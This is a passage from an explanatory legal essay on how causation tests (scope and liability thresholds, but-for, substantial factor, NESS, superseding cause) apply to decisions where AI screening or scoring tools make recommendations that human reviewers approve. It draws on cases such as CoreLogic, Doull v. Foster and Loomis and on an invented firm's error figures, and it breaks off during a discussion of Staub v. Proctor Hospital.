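# Causation thresholds in joint human and AI decisions, and what they do to human oversight

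## Joint decisions, causation thresholds and human reviewers

In a joint decision, an AI system produces a score, ranking or recommendation, and a person makes or approves the final decision. Employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and hospitals now decide many cases this way. Courts and regulators then have to determine how much the system contributed, because legal duties often depend on it. A causation threshold is how much the AI system or a party's conduct must contribute to the outcome before a legal duty or liability applies. The threshold that legislators and judges set affects who can sue, who must pay and how much firms spend on human reviewers.

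A refused rental application in Connecticut, described in the US federal appeals court ruling *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2d Cir. 2026), shows the difficulty. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move from a one-bedroom to a two-bedroom apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran Mikhail's details through CrimSAFE, a screening product from the company CoreLogic. The report came back "Record(s) Found". The on-site manager could see only that result, and WinnResidential refused the application. Arroyo learned eight months later that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. By April 2017 the charge was gone. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, ten days after a state hearing and about fourteen months after refusing him.

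CoreLogic and WinnResidential each had grounds to say the other caused the refusal. CoreLogic searched its database and produced the result. But WinnResidential had chosen the criteria, including which kinds of offence counted and how many years back to look, and it could have approved Mikhail anyway. CoreLogic's report also included a request that the landlord verify that the records applied to the applicant. In its refusal letter, which never reached the Arroyos, WinnResidential wrote that CoreLogic had not made the decision. But before the state's human rights commission, WinnResidential denied knowing the facts behind the criminal findings, because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

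CrimSAFE only filters records by fixed criteria, so it is much simpler than a model that learns from data, but the division of labour is the same. In AI terms, WinnResidential was the deployer (the organisation that uses a system for decisions) and CoreLogic was the developer (the organisation that builds or sells it).

### Scope and liability

Arroyo argued that CoreLogic's screening disproportionately affected Hispanic applicants. She sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, and lost twice, for different reasons.

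The trial judge first held that the Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord decided which records mattered and whether to turn an applicant away. That is a scope threshold, meaning a causation threshold that determines whether a statute covers the system or, as here, the company supplying it. The appeal judges rejected this approach because the Act excludes no class of defendants. They held that Arroyo instead had to prove that CoreLogic proximately caused the refusal, which requires a direct relation between the conduct and the harm, not just a foreseeable one. This is a liability threshold, which determines whether a party is legally responsible for a particular harm. CoreLogic's conduct did not meet it because, as the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2026) reports, the housing provider controlled the rest of the process and made the final decision after reviewing the background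 report.

CoreLogic won either way, but the difference matters a good deal for future applicants. On the trial judge's reasoning, the Act does not cover a company that leaves the final choice to landlords, whatever its product does to the people it screens. On the appeal court's reasoning, the Act still applies to such a company, so a plaintiff with better facts can bring another claim.

Fortune (2024) reported that a management company turned down a renter named Louis after screening her through a service called SafeRent. She sent references from two landlords showing sixteen years of rent paid early or on time. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome". If the landlord's control over the final decision is what protected CoreLogic, a renter may have a stronger case against a screening company when the landlord disclaims that control.

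The *Arroyo Opening Brief* (2023) argued that an adverse CrimSAFE report directly and foreseeably makes housing harder to obtain, and that a landlord's ability to disregard the report does not change this. The argument has some merit, because the fact that a landlord could have looked further is little evidence that anyone did. But the judges worried about extending liability too far. Housing is connected to so much of economic life that a violation causes "ripples of harm", a phrase the Second Circuit took from earlier Supreme Court cases, and Congress had not indicated that it meant to provide a remedy for all of them. Some limit is necessary, and the court set it at the first step after the defendant's conduct.

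Legislators sometimes use the same words in both places, which can cause confusion. For example, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers systems that deployers use to "materially influence" decisions about matters such as jobs, leases, loans and insurance. If a system meets that threshold, the deployer must give notice, keep records and, after a refusal, offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The governor signed the bill in May 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a pending challenge by the company x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

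The same phrase also appears as one of several conditions for the developer's liability for discrimination. The claim must rest on a breach of existing anti-discrimination law, and the deployer must have used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. Each company is then liable according to its share of the fault. So a system can influence a decision enough to require a notice without making its developer liable to the applicant.

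The term "substantial factor" can be even more misleading. In tort law it means a contribution important enough to count as a cause, but legislators who use it in AI statutes define it however they choose. A lawyer who applies one meaning in the other setting may get the wrong answer.

Scope and liability thresholds also apply at different times. A firm can read a scope threshold before it buys a system and arrange its procedures accordingly for a whole class of decisions. A court applies a liability threshold after someone has suffered harm, based on what happened in that case. A human reviewer can affect whether either threshold is met. California's privacy rules, for instance, exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. Colorado's statute has no such blanket exclusion, but the law firm ZwillGen suggests that a company might still argue that its system does not materially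 influence the result if its reviewers check every output against the inputs and use independent judgment.

### Two views of the person who signs

The usual argument for involving a person is that the system assists, the person checks its output, and accountability survives. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls this argument intuitive and politically reassuring, but questions it. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe what the checking could involve. A reviewer can catch plain factual errors and notice when a sound general prediction does not fit the case. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust for that. In Mikhail Arroyo's case,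 anyone who had checked the record behind "Record(s) Found" would have seen an unproven shoplifting charge.

The same paper cites Michigan, where the unemployment agency let a system named MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin to garnish their wages with nobody checking. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases a person had reviewed. The cases that went to reviewers may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the reviewers helped, and a 44 percent error rate is dreadful in its own right. Still, defenders of human review would predict a difference in this direction.

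Workers have their own reasons for wanting the role. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys recent American bills and finds that unions and professional associations backed many of the stronger ones, arguing that front-line workers know things that are missing from the data. Washington State, for example, passed a law in 2026 requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit.

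A human reviewer can also be someone to hold to account. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may legitimately bear responsibility for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. This is close to what lawyers call meaningful review, in which the reviewer has the authority, information, training and time to reach a different result, and uses them.

Those who disagree start by observing that a firm can gain from the reviewer's presence even if none of this is true. Crootof and colleagues point out that where liability falls on whoever was involved at the last moment, a system's designers and operators have a reason to make sure that somebody was, and the incentive "carries no requirement that the human be effective". They add that a human decision-maker can also take a product out of a costly regulatory category and make a government decision harder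 to challenge as procedurally unfair.

The researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call the person in this position a "liability sponge". Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the term to the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. Uber settled with the family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. There was some reason to blame the driver, who had been streaming a television show, but Htin argues that people assigned to watch a machine that nearly always works will stop watching, and that a company relying on their vigilance should know this. People also show a related tendency called automation bias, in which they follow a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong.

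Htin describes a similar problem in office work, where a social worker who overrides a risk score before a tragedy takes the blame for ignoring the data, and one who follows a biased score takes the blame for enforcing the bias. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that arrangements with a human reviewer often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and warns lawmakers against "scapegoating" the reviewer.

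The critics are referring to nominal review, in which a person with formal authority in practice approves the machine's output without examining the case. Some legislation encourages this. Khan describes bills under which any human review of, for example, a healthcare document exempts the business from disclosing that it used AI, so a cursory glance can become an "escape clause".

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one describes a reviewer who has real control and the other a reviewer who lacks it, and both can have the same job title. The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), writes that effective control need not lie where the human signature appears. She also cautions that poor oversight does not by itself make anyone liable, because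 a claimant still has to show that it caused the harm, a point that critics of nominal review tend to skip. Nor does having a powerless reviewer automatically shift liability to the deployer or the developer, since someone still has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered.

Blame can also shift between companies without any individual being held responsible. No property manager was held responsible for what happened to Mikhail Arroyo. His mother settled with WinnResidential, and CoreLogic avoided liability because another firm made the final decision.

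### An invented firm with 100,000 applications

An invented example makes it possible to compare the legal tests on the same facts. A firm handles 100,000 applications a year with an AI system that recommends approval or refusal, and an employee signs every decision. In 5,000 cases the system wrongly recommends refusal. (It may also approve people it should refuse, but the example leaves those errors aside.) The firm can choose between two kinds of review:

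| | Nominal review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Wrongful refusals caught | 250 | 3,000 |
| Wrongful refusals left | 4,750 | 2,000 |
| Reviewers' time per year | about 280 hours | about 16,700 hours |

In this example, the nominal version is about seven weeks' work for one person, while the careful version needs something like ten full-time staff. With careful review, 2,750 more people a year get the decision they should have had, but 2,000 still do not.

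An outsider would have trouble telling from the firm's records whether it used nominal or careful review. The obvious statistic to check is the override rate, the share of machine recommendations that reviewers change. If reviewers change only wrong recommendations, the rate is 0.25 percent under nominal review and 3 percent under careful review. But a firm whose system made only 250 errors, and whose reviewers caught them all, would also report 0.25 percent. A low rate can mean inattentive reviewers or an excellent system, and an outsider would need to know the system's error rate to tell which.

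Suppose that a legislature exempts every decision that a person signs, or that a court treats the signature as the only cause that counts. A ten-second review then gives the firm the same legal protection as a ten-minute one, in a sixtieth of the time. The firm's legal exposure may fall to nothing while the number of wrongful refusals falls by only 5 percent. An arrangement like this, which lowers a firm's exposure without a matching reduction in harm, is a liability shield. If the protection depends instead on what the reviewer examined and was free to change, the ten-minute review may become worth its cost to the firm. The central question about any threshold is therefore which of the two reviews it rewards.

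## But-for and substantial-factor tests in a joint decision

Negligence law in the United States normally uses the but-for test as its threshold for causation. A court imagines the same events without the defendant's wrongful conduct, and if the harm would have happened anyway, the conduct did not cause it. Judges treat this question of factual cause separately from proximate cause, the issue that decided the CoreLogic case.

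The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021) shows how the but-for test can excuse people who were careless. Laura Doull visited her doctor's practice three times in the spring of 2011 with shortness of breath, which the nurse practitioner attributed to asthma and allergies. Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and in 2015 she died of complications from the disease that followed. The jury found that the nurse practitioner had negligently missed the clots and that the supervising doctor had also been negligent, but it held neither of them liable. An expert for the defence had testified that the disease was already months old and that a diagnosis that spring would not have changed the outcome. A reviewer who signs without reading the file can likewise argue that reading it would not have changed the result.

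In civil cases, the claimant must prove that the causal link is "more likely than not", meaning its probability is above 50 percent. If the claimant meets this standard, the court treats the link as certain and awards full damages; otherwise, the claimant gets nothing. Douer and Meyer (2023) object in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that it seems wrong to treat one explanation as certain when it is only slightly more probable than another. Over thousands of similar decisions, this rule can have large effects.

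### What to compare the refusal with

With nominal review, the hypothetical firm wrongly refuses 4,750 people a year. To test whether particular conduct caused a refusal, a court must decide what to change in the imagined version of events. Robertson (2009) describes the usual method, in which the court corrects the defendant's conduct just enough to make it non-negligent, changes nothing else, and asks whether the claimant would probably have avoided the injury.

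An applicant can challenge a joint decision on at least two grounds. If the complaint is that the firm used the AI output at all, the court has to ask what the reviewer would have decided without it. If the complaint is about the ten-second review, the court asks what a careful reviewer would have changed after seeing the same output. The answers depend on facts about the reviewers, so the table gives two possibilities for each comparison.

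| What the court changes | Assumption | Refusals that would have happened anyway | Refusals that would not | Probability for each applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | Unaided reviewers would have refused 30% of the 4,750 | 1,425 | 3,325 | 70% |
| No AI output | Unaided reviewers would have refused 60% | 2,850 | 1,900 | 40% |
| Careful review | Catches 3,000 of the original 5,000 errors | 2,000 | 2,750 | 58% |
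| Careful review | Catches 2,000 of the original 5,000 errors | 3,000 | 1,750 | 37% |

If unaided reviewers would have refused 30 percent of the 4,750 applicants, the AI output is the probable cause of each refusal. All 4,750 can then meet the standard, including the 1,425 who would have been refused anyway. If the figure is 60 percent, the AI output harmed 1,900 people, but every claim fails because nobody can say which 1,900. The number harmed falls by 43 percent, from 3,325 to 1,900, while successful claims fall to zero. In the second case, a rule that paid each applicant 40 percent of the loss would keep the firm's total liability proportional to the harm, but ordinary negligence law doesn't award damages this way.

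The careful-review comparison excludes the 250 errors that nominal review already catches. Careful review would have saved another 2,750 people, or 58 percent of those the firm refused, so the nominal review is itself a probable cause. If careful reviewers could catch only 2,000 errors, the figure would be 37 percent and those claims would fail as well. The break-even point is catching 2,625 of the 5,000 errors. A firm whose system makes errors that are hard to spot therefore has a better defence for its careless review than a firm whose system makes obvious ones.

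The 70 percent and the 58 percent add up to more than 100 because a harm can have any number of but-for causes. The plaintiffs in Doull's case assumed that a but-for cause had to be the only cause, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court corrected them. An applicant can therefore show that the AI output and the poor review were each probably a but-for cause of the harm. The two comparisons can also give opposite answers. If unaided reviewers would have refused 60 percent but careful ones would have caught 3,000 errors, the claim about the AI output fails and the claim about the review succeeds.

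Someone suing the developer over a badly built model would instead need to compare the faulty model with a sound one. Nominal reviewers approve nearly everything the system recommends for approval, so with a sound model they would have approved nearly all of the 4,750. The reviewer's passivity therefore strengthens the factual case against the developer. Whether the reviewer's signature is a superseding cause, which would relieve the developer of liability, is a separate legal question.

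### From group figures to one applicant

Courts have faced a similar problem with toxic substances, where studies can show that exposure raises the rate of a disease but not whose disease it caused. A draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, describes the usual reasoning. If exposed people get the disease more than twice as often as unexposed people, a jury may infer that the exposure probably caused a claimant's illness, because more than half of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without it. The same logic applies to the table, where the AI output multiplies these applicants' risk of refusal by 3.3 at 30 percent but by only about 1.7 at 60 percent.

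The draft also warns courts against making a doubled risk a fixed requirement, because evidence about the individual can move the probability either way. Suppose that, in the 60 percent case, 2,000 of the applicants had straightforward files and unaided reviewers would have refused only 400 of them. The other 2,750 had messy files, and unaided reviewers would have refused 2,450. Unaided reviewers would still have refused 60 percent of applicants overall, but each applicant with a straightforward file has an 80 percent chance of being someone they would not have refused. An applicant who can show that their file was straightforward therefore has a strong claim, even though it looked hopeless in the aggregate.

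To show that, an applicant needs the firm's records, such as decisions from before it bought the system or a sample of files that reviewers decided without seeing the output. A before-and-after count of wrongful refusals could mislead, because unaided reviewers would also have refused some people whom the system correctly approved, and those errors offset the ones the system introduced. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, warns that claimants may struggle to establish even a basic case when AI is involved, partly because a model's own designers often can't understand its decisions.

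Courts can sometimes shift the burden of proof. Under the American Law Institute's draft, the burden shifts when a claimant sues all the wrongdoers who created the risk and proves that at least one of them caused the harm, but cannot reasonably prove which. The rule might help an applicant who knows that either a careless developer or a careless deployer was to blame. It wouldn't help where the rival explanation is that an honest reviewer would have refused the application anyway.

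### When the model and the reviewer would both have refused

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. In the standard example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either could have destroyed alone. Without one fire, the other would still have burned the house down, so neither is a but-for cause and both people who carelessly started them escape liability. Courts found this result unacceptable, and lawyers usually cite *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota decision involving a railway company.

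The substantial-factor test came out of this problem. The first two Restatements, of 1939 and 1965, allowed a jury to treat a negligent act as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the harm, even though another force would have been enough by itself. They required but-for cause in every other kind of case, but they used the phrase "substantial factor" for negligence in general. Courts also adopted it for asbestos and other toxic exposures, where a claimant often cannot show which exposure was necessary. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* notes that the shared label led people to confuse these exposure cases with cases like *Anderson*.

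In Doull v. Foster (2021), Massachusetts's highest court dropped the substantial-factor test for most negligence cases but kept it for toxic exposure cases. The court held that the wording could mislead a jury in both directions. "Substantial" sounds more demanding than but-for cause, so jurors might excuse someone whose contribution was small but necessary. Or they might be so struck by serious negligence that they never ask whether it made any difference. Two justices agreed with the result but objected to the change, which they thought would hurt people with legitimate claims without clarifying anything. Their concern has some force for joint decisions, where the but-for test can defeat 4,750 claims at once. But the substantial-factor test would help those applicants only by letting a jury skip the question of whether the negligence made a difference, and it gives jurors no guidance on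 how much influence is enough.

The third Restatement keeps the exception but no longer uses the "substantial factor" label. Under section 27, if several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Sebok (2024) reads this as a firm endorsement of *Anderson*. The Massachusetts court adopted the rule with the explicit condition that each cause must be operating when the harm occurs.

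Richard Wright, a law professor, offered a more general solution, known as the NESS test, in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that actually existed and together were enough to produce the outcome. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to earlier work by H.L.A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. Each fire passes the test. One fire, the dry wood and the wind form a set that was enough to destroy the house without the other fire. The dry wood and the wind alone would not have been enough, so the fire was a necessary element of that set.

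Suppose a firm has its reviewer read each file and record a verdict before seeing the model's recommendation. The firm refuses an applicant if either the verdict or the recommendation is negative, and in this case both are.

- Under the but-for test, neither caused the refusal, because the other would have produced it alone.
- Under the substantial-factor test, a jury could find that either or both were causes.
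- Under section 27, both are causes.
- Under NESS, both are causes. The model's recommendation and the firm's one-refusal rule form one sufficient set, and the reviewer's verdict and the same rule form another.

In the usual arrangement, the reviewer sees the recommendation first and signs after ten seconds, but would also have refused the applicant after reading the file. The but-for test again does not count the model as a cause. Section 27 gives the applicant little help, because the reviewer's own judgment never operated as a second cause. The recommendation and the signature were together enough for the refusal, and the judgment that the reviewer never made was not one of the conditions that actually existed. Under NESS, the model's recommendation is therefore a cause in all 4,750 cases, whatever unaided reviewers would have done.

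That matches the ordinary understanding of what happened better than the but-for answer does. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue more broadly that the but-for criterion is inadequate and that NESS should replace it. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's account the most successful and influential recent work in the area, though they question what "sufficient" must mean when one cause pre-empts another.

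Not all 4,750 should necessarily receive damages, because an applicant whom a fair reviewer would have refused is arguably no worse off. Wright treats this question separately from causation, as the title of *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* indicates. The Restatement does too. According to Sebok's *Damages*, a later section on remedies makes two wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages when each one's act was sufficient to cause the harm, and deals separately with a wrongful cause that coincides with an innocent one. The distinction between wrongful and innocent causes matters for joint decisions because a reviewer can make an honest mistake without breaking any legal duty.

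The same problem arises when both parties fail to act. If a developer leaves out a warning that a criminal record is unproven, and the reviewer never reads warnings, then neither failure counts as a cause under a strict but-for test, because the reviewer would have missed the warning and there was no warning to read. A court could treat the two failures like the two fires, but it would have to work out what people would have done with information they never had, which is much harder than tracing a fire.

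The NESS test is also less helpful to applicants who complain about nominal review. Wright argues that an omission contributes to a harm when it causes the failure of a process that would have prevented the harm. If a careful reviewer would also have missed the error, there was no such process. The applicant therefore still has to ask whether careful review would have made a difference, as in Doull's case.

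### Discrimination claims

The US Supreme Court has carried the but-for test from tort law into employment discrimination law, so it matters for hiring systems. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Court held that a worker who alleges age discrimination must prove that age was a but-for cause of the employer's decision. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), it applied the same standard under Title VII, the main federal statute on workplace discrimination, to workers who say their employer retaliated against them for complaining of discrimination.

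*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned employers who dismissed workers for being gay or transgender, made clear that the but-for standard can also favour workers, because a protected trait only has to be one of the but-for causes. The Court called this a "sweeping standard", in a passage the Massachusetts judges quoted in Doull's case. If a model lowers a woman's score because of her sex and she would otherwise have got the job, the employer can't avoid liability by showing that the reviewer's opinion of her interview was also a but-for cause of the refusal.

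Title VII also has a lower threshold for claims about race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991 a worker has been able to prove a violation by showing that the trait was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also contributed. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court can still declare the practice unlawful, forbid it and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order the employer to hire the worker. Justice Anthony Kennedy had objected in 1989 that any standard below but-for was "a decision to impose liability without causation". Congress partly accepted such liability, and limited the remedies accordingly.

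Suppose a model gives a 58-year-old woman a lower score because of her age and sex, but the reviewer would have rejected her anyway for lacking a required licence. Her federal age claim fails. Her sex claim can succeed in part, and the employer has to prove that it would have rejected her over the licence alone. But Congress wrote the rule governing her sex claim with human motives in mind, and a model has none. She would probably have to show that someone knowingly relied on a score that took her sex into account, or bring a different claim based on the system's unequal effects.

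### The decision-maker's word

Evidence that the result would have been the same often comes from the person who made the decision. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), that person was a judge. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high scores on all three scales of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison.

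At the sentencing hearing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools. The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision. When Loomis later asked for a new hearing, the same judge said the score had merely corroborated the other findings and the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it.

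The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. It concluded that the score had not been determinative, and even that the judge had given it "little or no weight". The case is not a pure test of but-for cause, because Loomis brought a constitutional claim, arguing that considering the score was wrong whatever difference it made. His lawyer conceded that the same sentence would have gone unchallenged if COMPAS had not been mentioned. But the judge's statement helped to defeat Loomis's argument by shifting attention to the outcome.

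The judge's statement may well have been true, since Loomis had a long record and the judge believed the prosecution's account of the shooting. It is still weak evidence, because it came after the challenge, from the judge whose decision was being challenged, and nobody could check it against a sentencing without the score. A reviewer at the invented firm could say the same about any refusal. If unaided reviewers would have refused only 30 percent of the wrongly refused applicants, the statement would be false for 70 percent of them, and a court hearing a single case would have no obvious way to tell.

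Who bears the burden of proof makes a large difference. A Wisconsin defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, whereas an employer using Title VII's same-decision rule has to prove that it would have made the same decision without the discriminatory factor.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court barred judges from using a risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community, and required them to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a concurrence that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. These limits encourage judges to give fuller reasons, but a judge who follows them also produces a record in which the score appears to have made no difference, whether or not it did. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor interviewed in Urban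 Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that the court's warnings would change much, because a high score still makes a minimum sentence much less likely.

### Measuring the reviewer's contribution

An alternative to asking reviewers what they would have done is to look for a pattern across many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, which is how information theory expresses uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If Y is the system's recommendation and Z is the final decision, the human share of responsibility is:

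Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the recommendation, calculated as −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible decision. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. The result is 0 if the recommendation always determines the decision, and 1 if the decision is statistically independent of the recommendation.

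Suppose the firm's system recommends refusing 20,000 of the 100,000 applicants, including the 5,000 errors, and reviewers change only errors. When the system recommends approval, the outcome is certain. When it recommends refusal, nominal reviewers approve 250 of the 20,000, or 1.25 percent, which leaves 0.097 bits of uncertainty. The system recommends refusal in a fifth of all cases, so H(Z | Y) is about 0.019. Dividing this by H(Z), which is 0.717, gives a reviewers' share of about 0.03. Careful reviewers approve 3,000 of the 20,000, so their share is 0.122 divided by 0.658, or about 0.19. Even careful reviewers have a low share because most of the recommendations were right and the reviewers left those unchanged.

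Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system in which a machine classifies targets and a person can always overrule it. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the human share fell below 20 percent, and at more than three times it was close to zero, even though the person had the final word. But if the operator weighed the possible errors very differently from the machine's designers, the share could rise to 40 or 50 percent, even when the machine was far better.

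*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the participants' measured contribution and their own sense of it. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

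The measure is useful for spotting a reviewer who adds nothing, but it cannot replace a legal test of causation. A reviewer who reversed 3,000 refusals would get 0.19 whether those refusals were right or wrong. One who tossed a coin for every applicant would get the maximum score of 1. A reviewer who ignored the AI output, studied every file and happened to agree with the system each time would get 0, even though the output had not affected any decision. The formula measures what the person added to the system's output, not what they would have done without it or what a more careful person would have changed.

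The entropy measure also describes an average over many decisions, while a court usually has one refusal in front of it. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that nobody can calculate the measure for a single past event, and they offer two substitutes. One estimates how much the person's own information, rather than the system's, shaped their view of the case. The other rates how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time. This rating is closer to what a court asks about negligence, but it takes the person's information as given. A reviewer who knows only what the screen shows may act reasonably in following it, while the applicant's complaint may be that the firm gave the reviewer only ten seconds to find out anything else.

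## When a human reviewer breaks the chain of causation

Even when the AI output was a factual cause of a refusal, the developer or deployer may escape liability because of what a person did next. Courts treat this as part of proximate cause, which limits how far responsibility extends from a wrongful act. A defendant can argue that a later act was a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier party of liability for the harm. In a joint decision, that later act would most obviously be the reviewer's signature.

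A later act usually does not break the chain of causation if the defendant could have foreseen it. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a contractor had put a single wooden barricade in front of a street excavation. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed through the barricade and hit a worker, who was severely burned by hot liquid enamel. New York's highest court held that a jury could still blame the contractor, because the danger of a car entering the site was what made it negligent to rely on such a flimsy barricade.

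The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Exxon Co. v. Sofec* (1996). A tanker broke loose from its mooring off Hawaii in a storm, and Exxon sued the companies behind the mooring. The captain had steered the ship to safety, but then failed to plot its position and ran it aground. The Court upheld a finding that his extraordinary negligence was a superseding cause of the loss. He had control of the ship, time to think and the means to find out where he was. A nominal reviewer with ten seconds per file has much less of all three, so a developer may find it easier to blame a reviewer who had every chance to catch an error than one who had almost none.

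This defence is of little use to deployers, because the reviewer is normally their own employee and American law holds employers responsible for their employees' negligence on the job. It matters mainly to developers, and to deployers whose reviewers are independent of them, as some doctors are.

### Whether predictable deference keeps developers liable

If reviewers predictably defer to machines, as many experiments suggest, a developer can foresee that they will miss its system's errors, and their failure to correct one should not break the chain of causation. Section 452 of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts supports this reasoning, because under it a third person's failure to prevent a harm does not ordinarily supersede the original negligence. At the invented firm, nominal reviewers miss 4,750 of the system's 5,000 wrongful refusals. A developer that knew how its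 customer worked would find it hard to argue that another miss was extraordinary.

But the argument applies nearly as well to careful review. The firm's careful reviewers still miss 2,000 errors, and a developer can foresee those misses too. If foreseeability is the only test, almost no review will end the developer's responsibility. A customer that pays for ten minutes of review per file would improve the developer's legal position only by reducing the number of people who could sue.

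That may be the right result, since the developer made the error in every case. But the error also has to be what harmed the applicant. The third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Suppose a developer carelessly lets its model treat dismissed charges as convictions. If a reviewer refuses an applicant because of a dismissed charge, the harm is the one the developer risked, however little attention the reviewer paid. If the reviewer notices the mistake and refuses anyway because he dislikes the applicant's accent, the harm comes from a different risk, and the developer can fairly say that the reviewer broke the chain.

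Section 452 also has an exception for cases where the whole duty to prevent the harm has shifted to someone else. Developers can try to shift it by contract, by requiring customers to verify every adverse result. CoreLogic's report included such a request. Under the section's commentary, courts should consider, among other things, how likely the other party is to take proper care. A developer would struggle to claim that it expected verification if its own usage logs showed approvals every ten seconds. It would have a better case if it had sold to a hospital with a serious review programme.

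The deference argument is weaker where a statute requires more than foreseeability, as in the CoreLogic case. The argument is fairly strong in ordinary negligence, but even there it only stops the developer from blaming the reviewer. The applicant still has to show that the developer was careless.

### Relying on a doctor's judgment

Under the learned-intermediary rule, a manufacturer of prescription drugs or medical devices generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctors who prescribe them. The doctor knows the patient, understands the risks and decides whether the treatment is suitable. A developer of diagnostic software could argue that it is in the same position as the manufacturer.

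A developer relying on the rule would first have to give doctors an adequate warning, which for an AI system would presumably mean telling them how often it errs and on which patients. The rule concerns warnings and does little for a manufacturer whose product is badly designed, so a developer that trained its model on unsuitable data could expect little help from it.

Courts have not let drug manufacturers rely on warning doctors alone where no doctor exercised individual judgment. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man contracted polio after taking a vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic, and a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have made sure warnings reached the recipients. The American Law Institute later stated more generally that a manufacturer must warn patients directly if it has reason to know that health-care providers will not be in a position to reduce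 the risk. A radiologist who has ten seconds to approve a result is arguably not in that position either, despite years of training.

A patient can still fail to prove causation, because the doctor may testify that a better warning would not have changed the prescription, much as the judge in Loomis's case said that the score had not changed the sentence. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a device for electroconvulsive therapy, California's Supreme Court held that a patient can also prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person would then have declined the treatment.

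A job applicant has no equivalent of the patient's doctor, because the employer makes the choice and the reviewer works for the employer. A doctor owes duties to the patient, whereas a reviewer at a bank or a property company usually owes the applicant very little. This is a good reason to doubt that the analogy holds outside medicine.

### Biased advice and an independent decision

Employment law has its own rule, called the "cat's paw", for decisions that look independent but rest on someone else's bias. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist whose two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it. Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, reviewed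 his personnel file and fired him. Nobody showed that Buck herself was hostile to the military.

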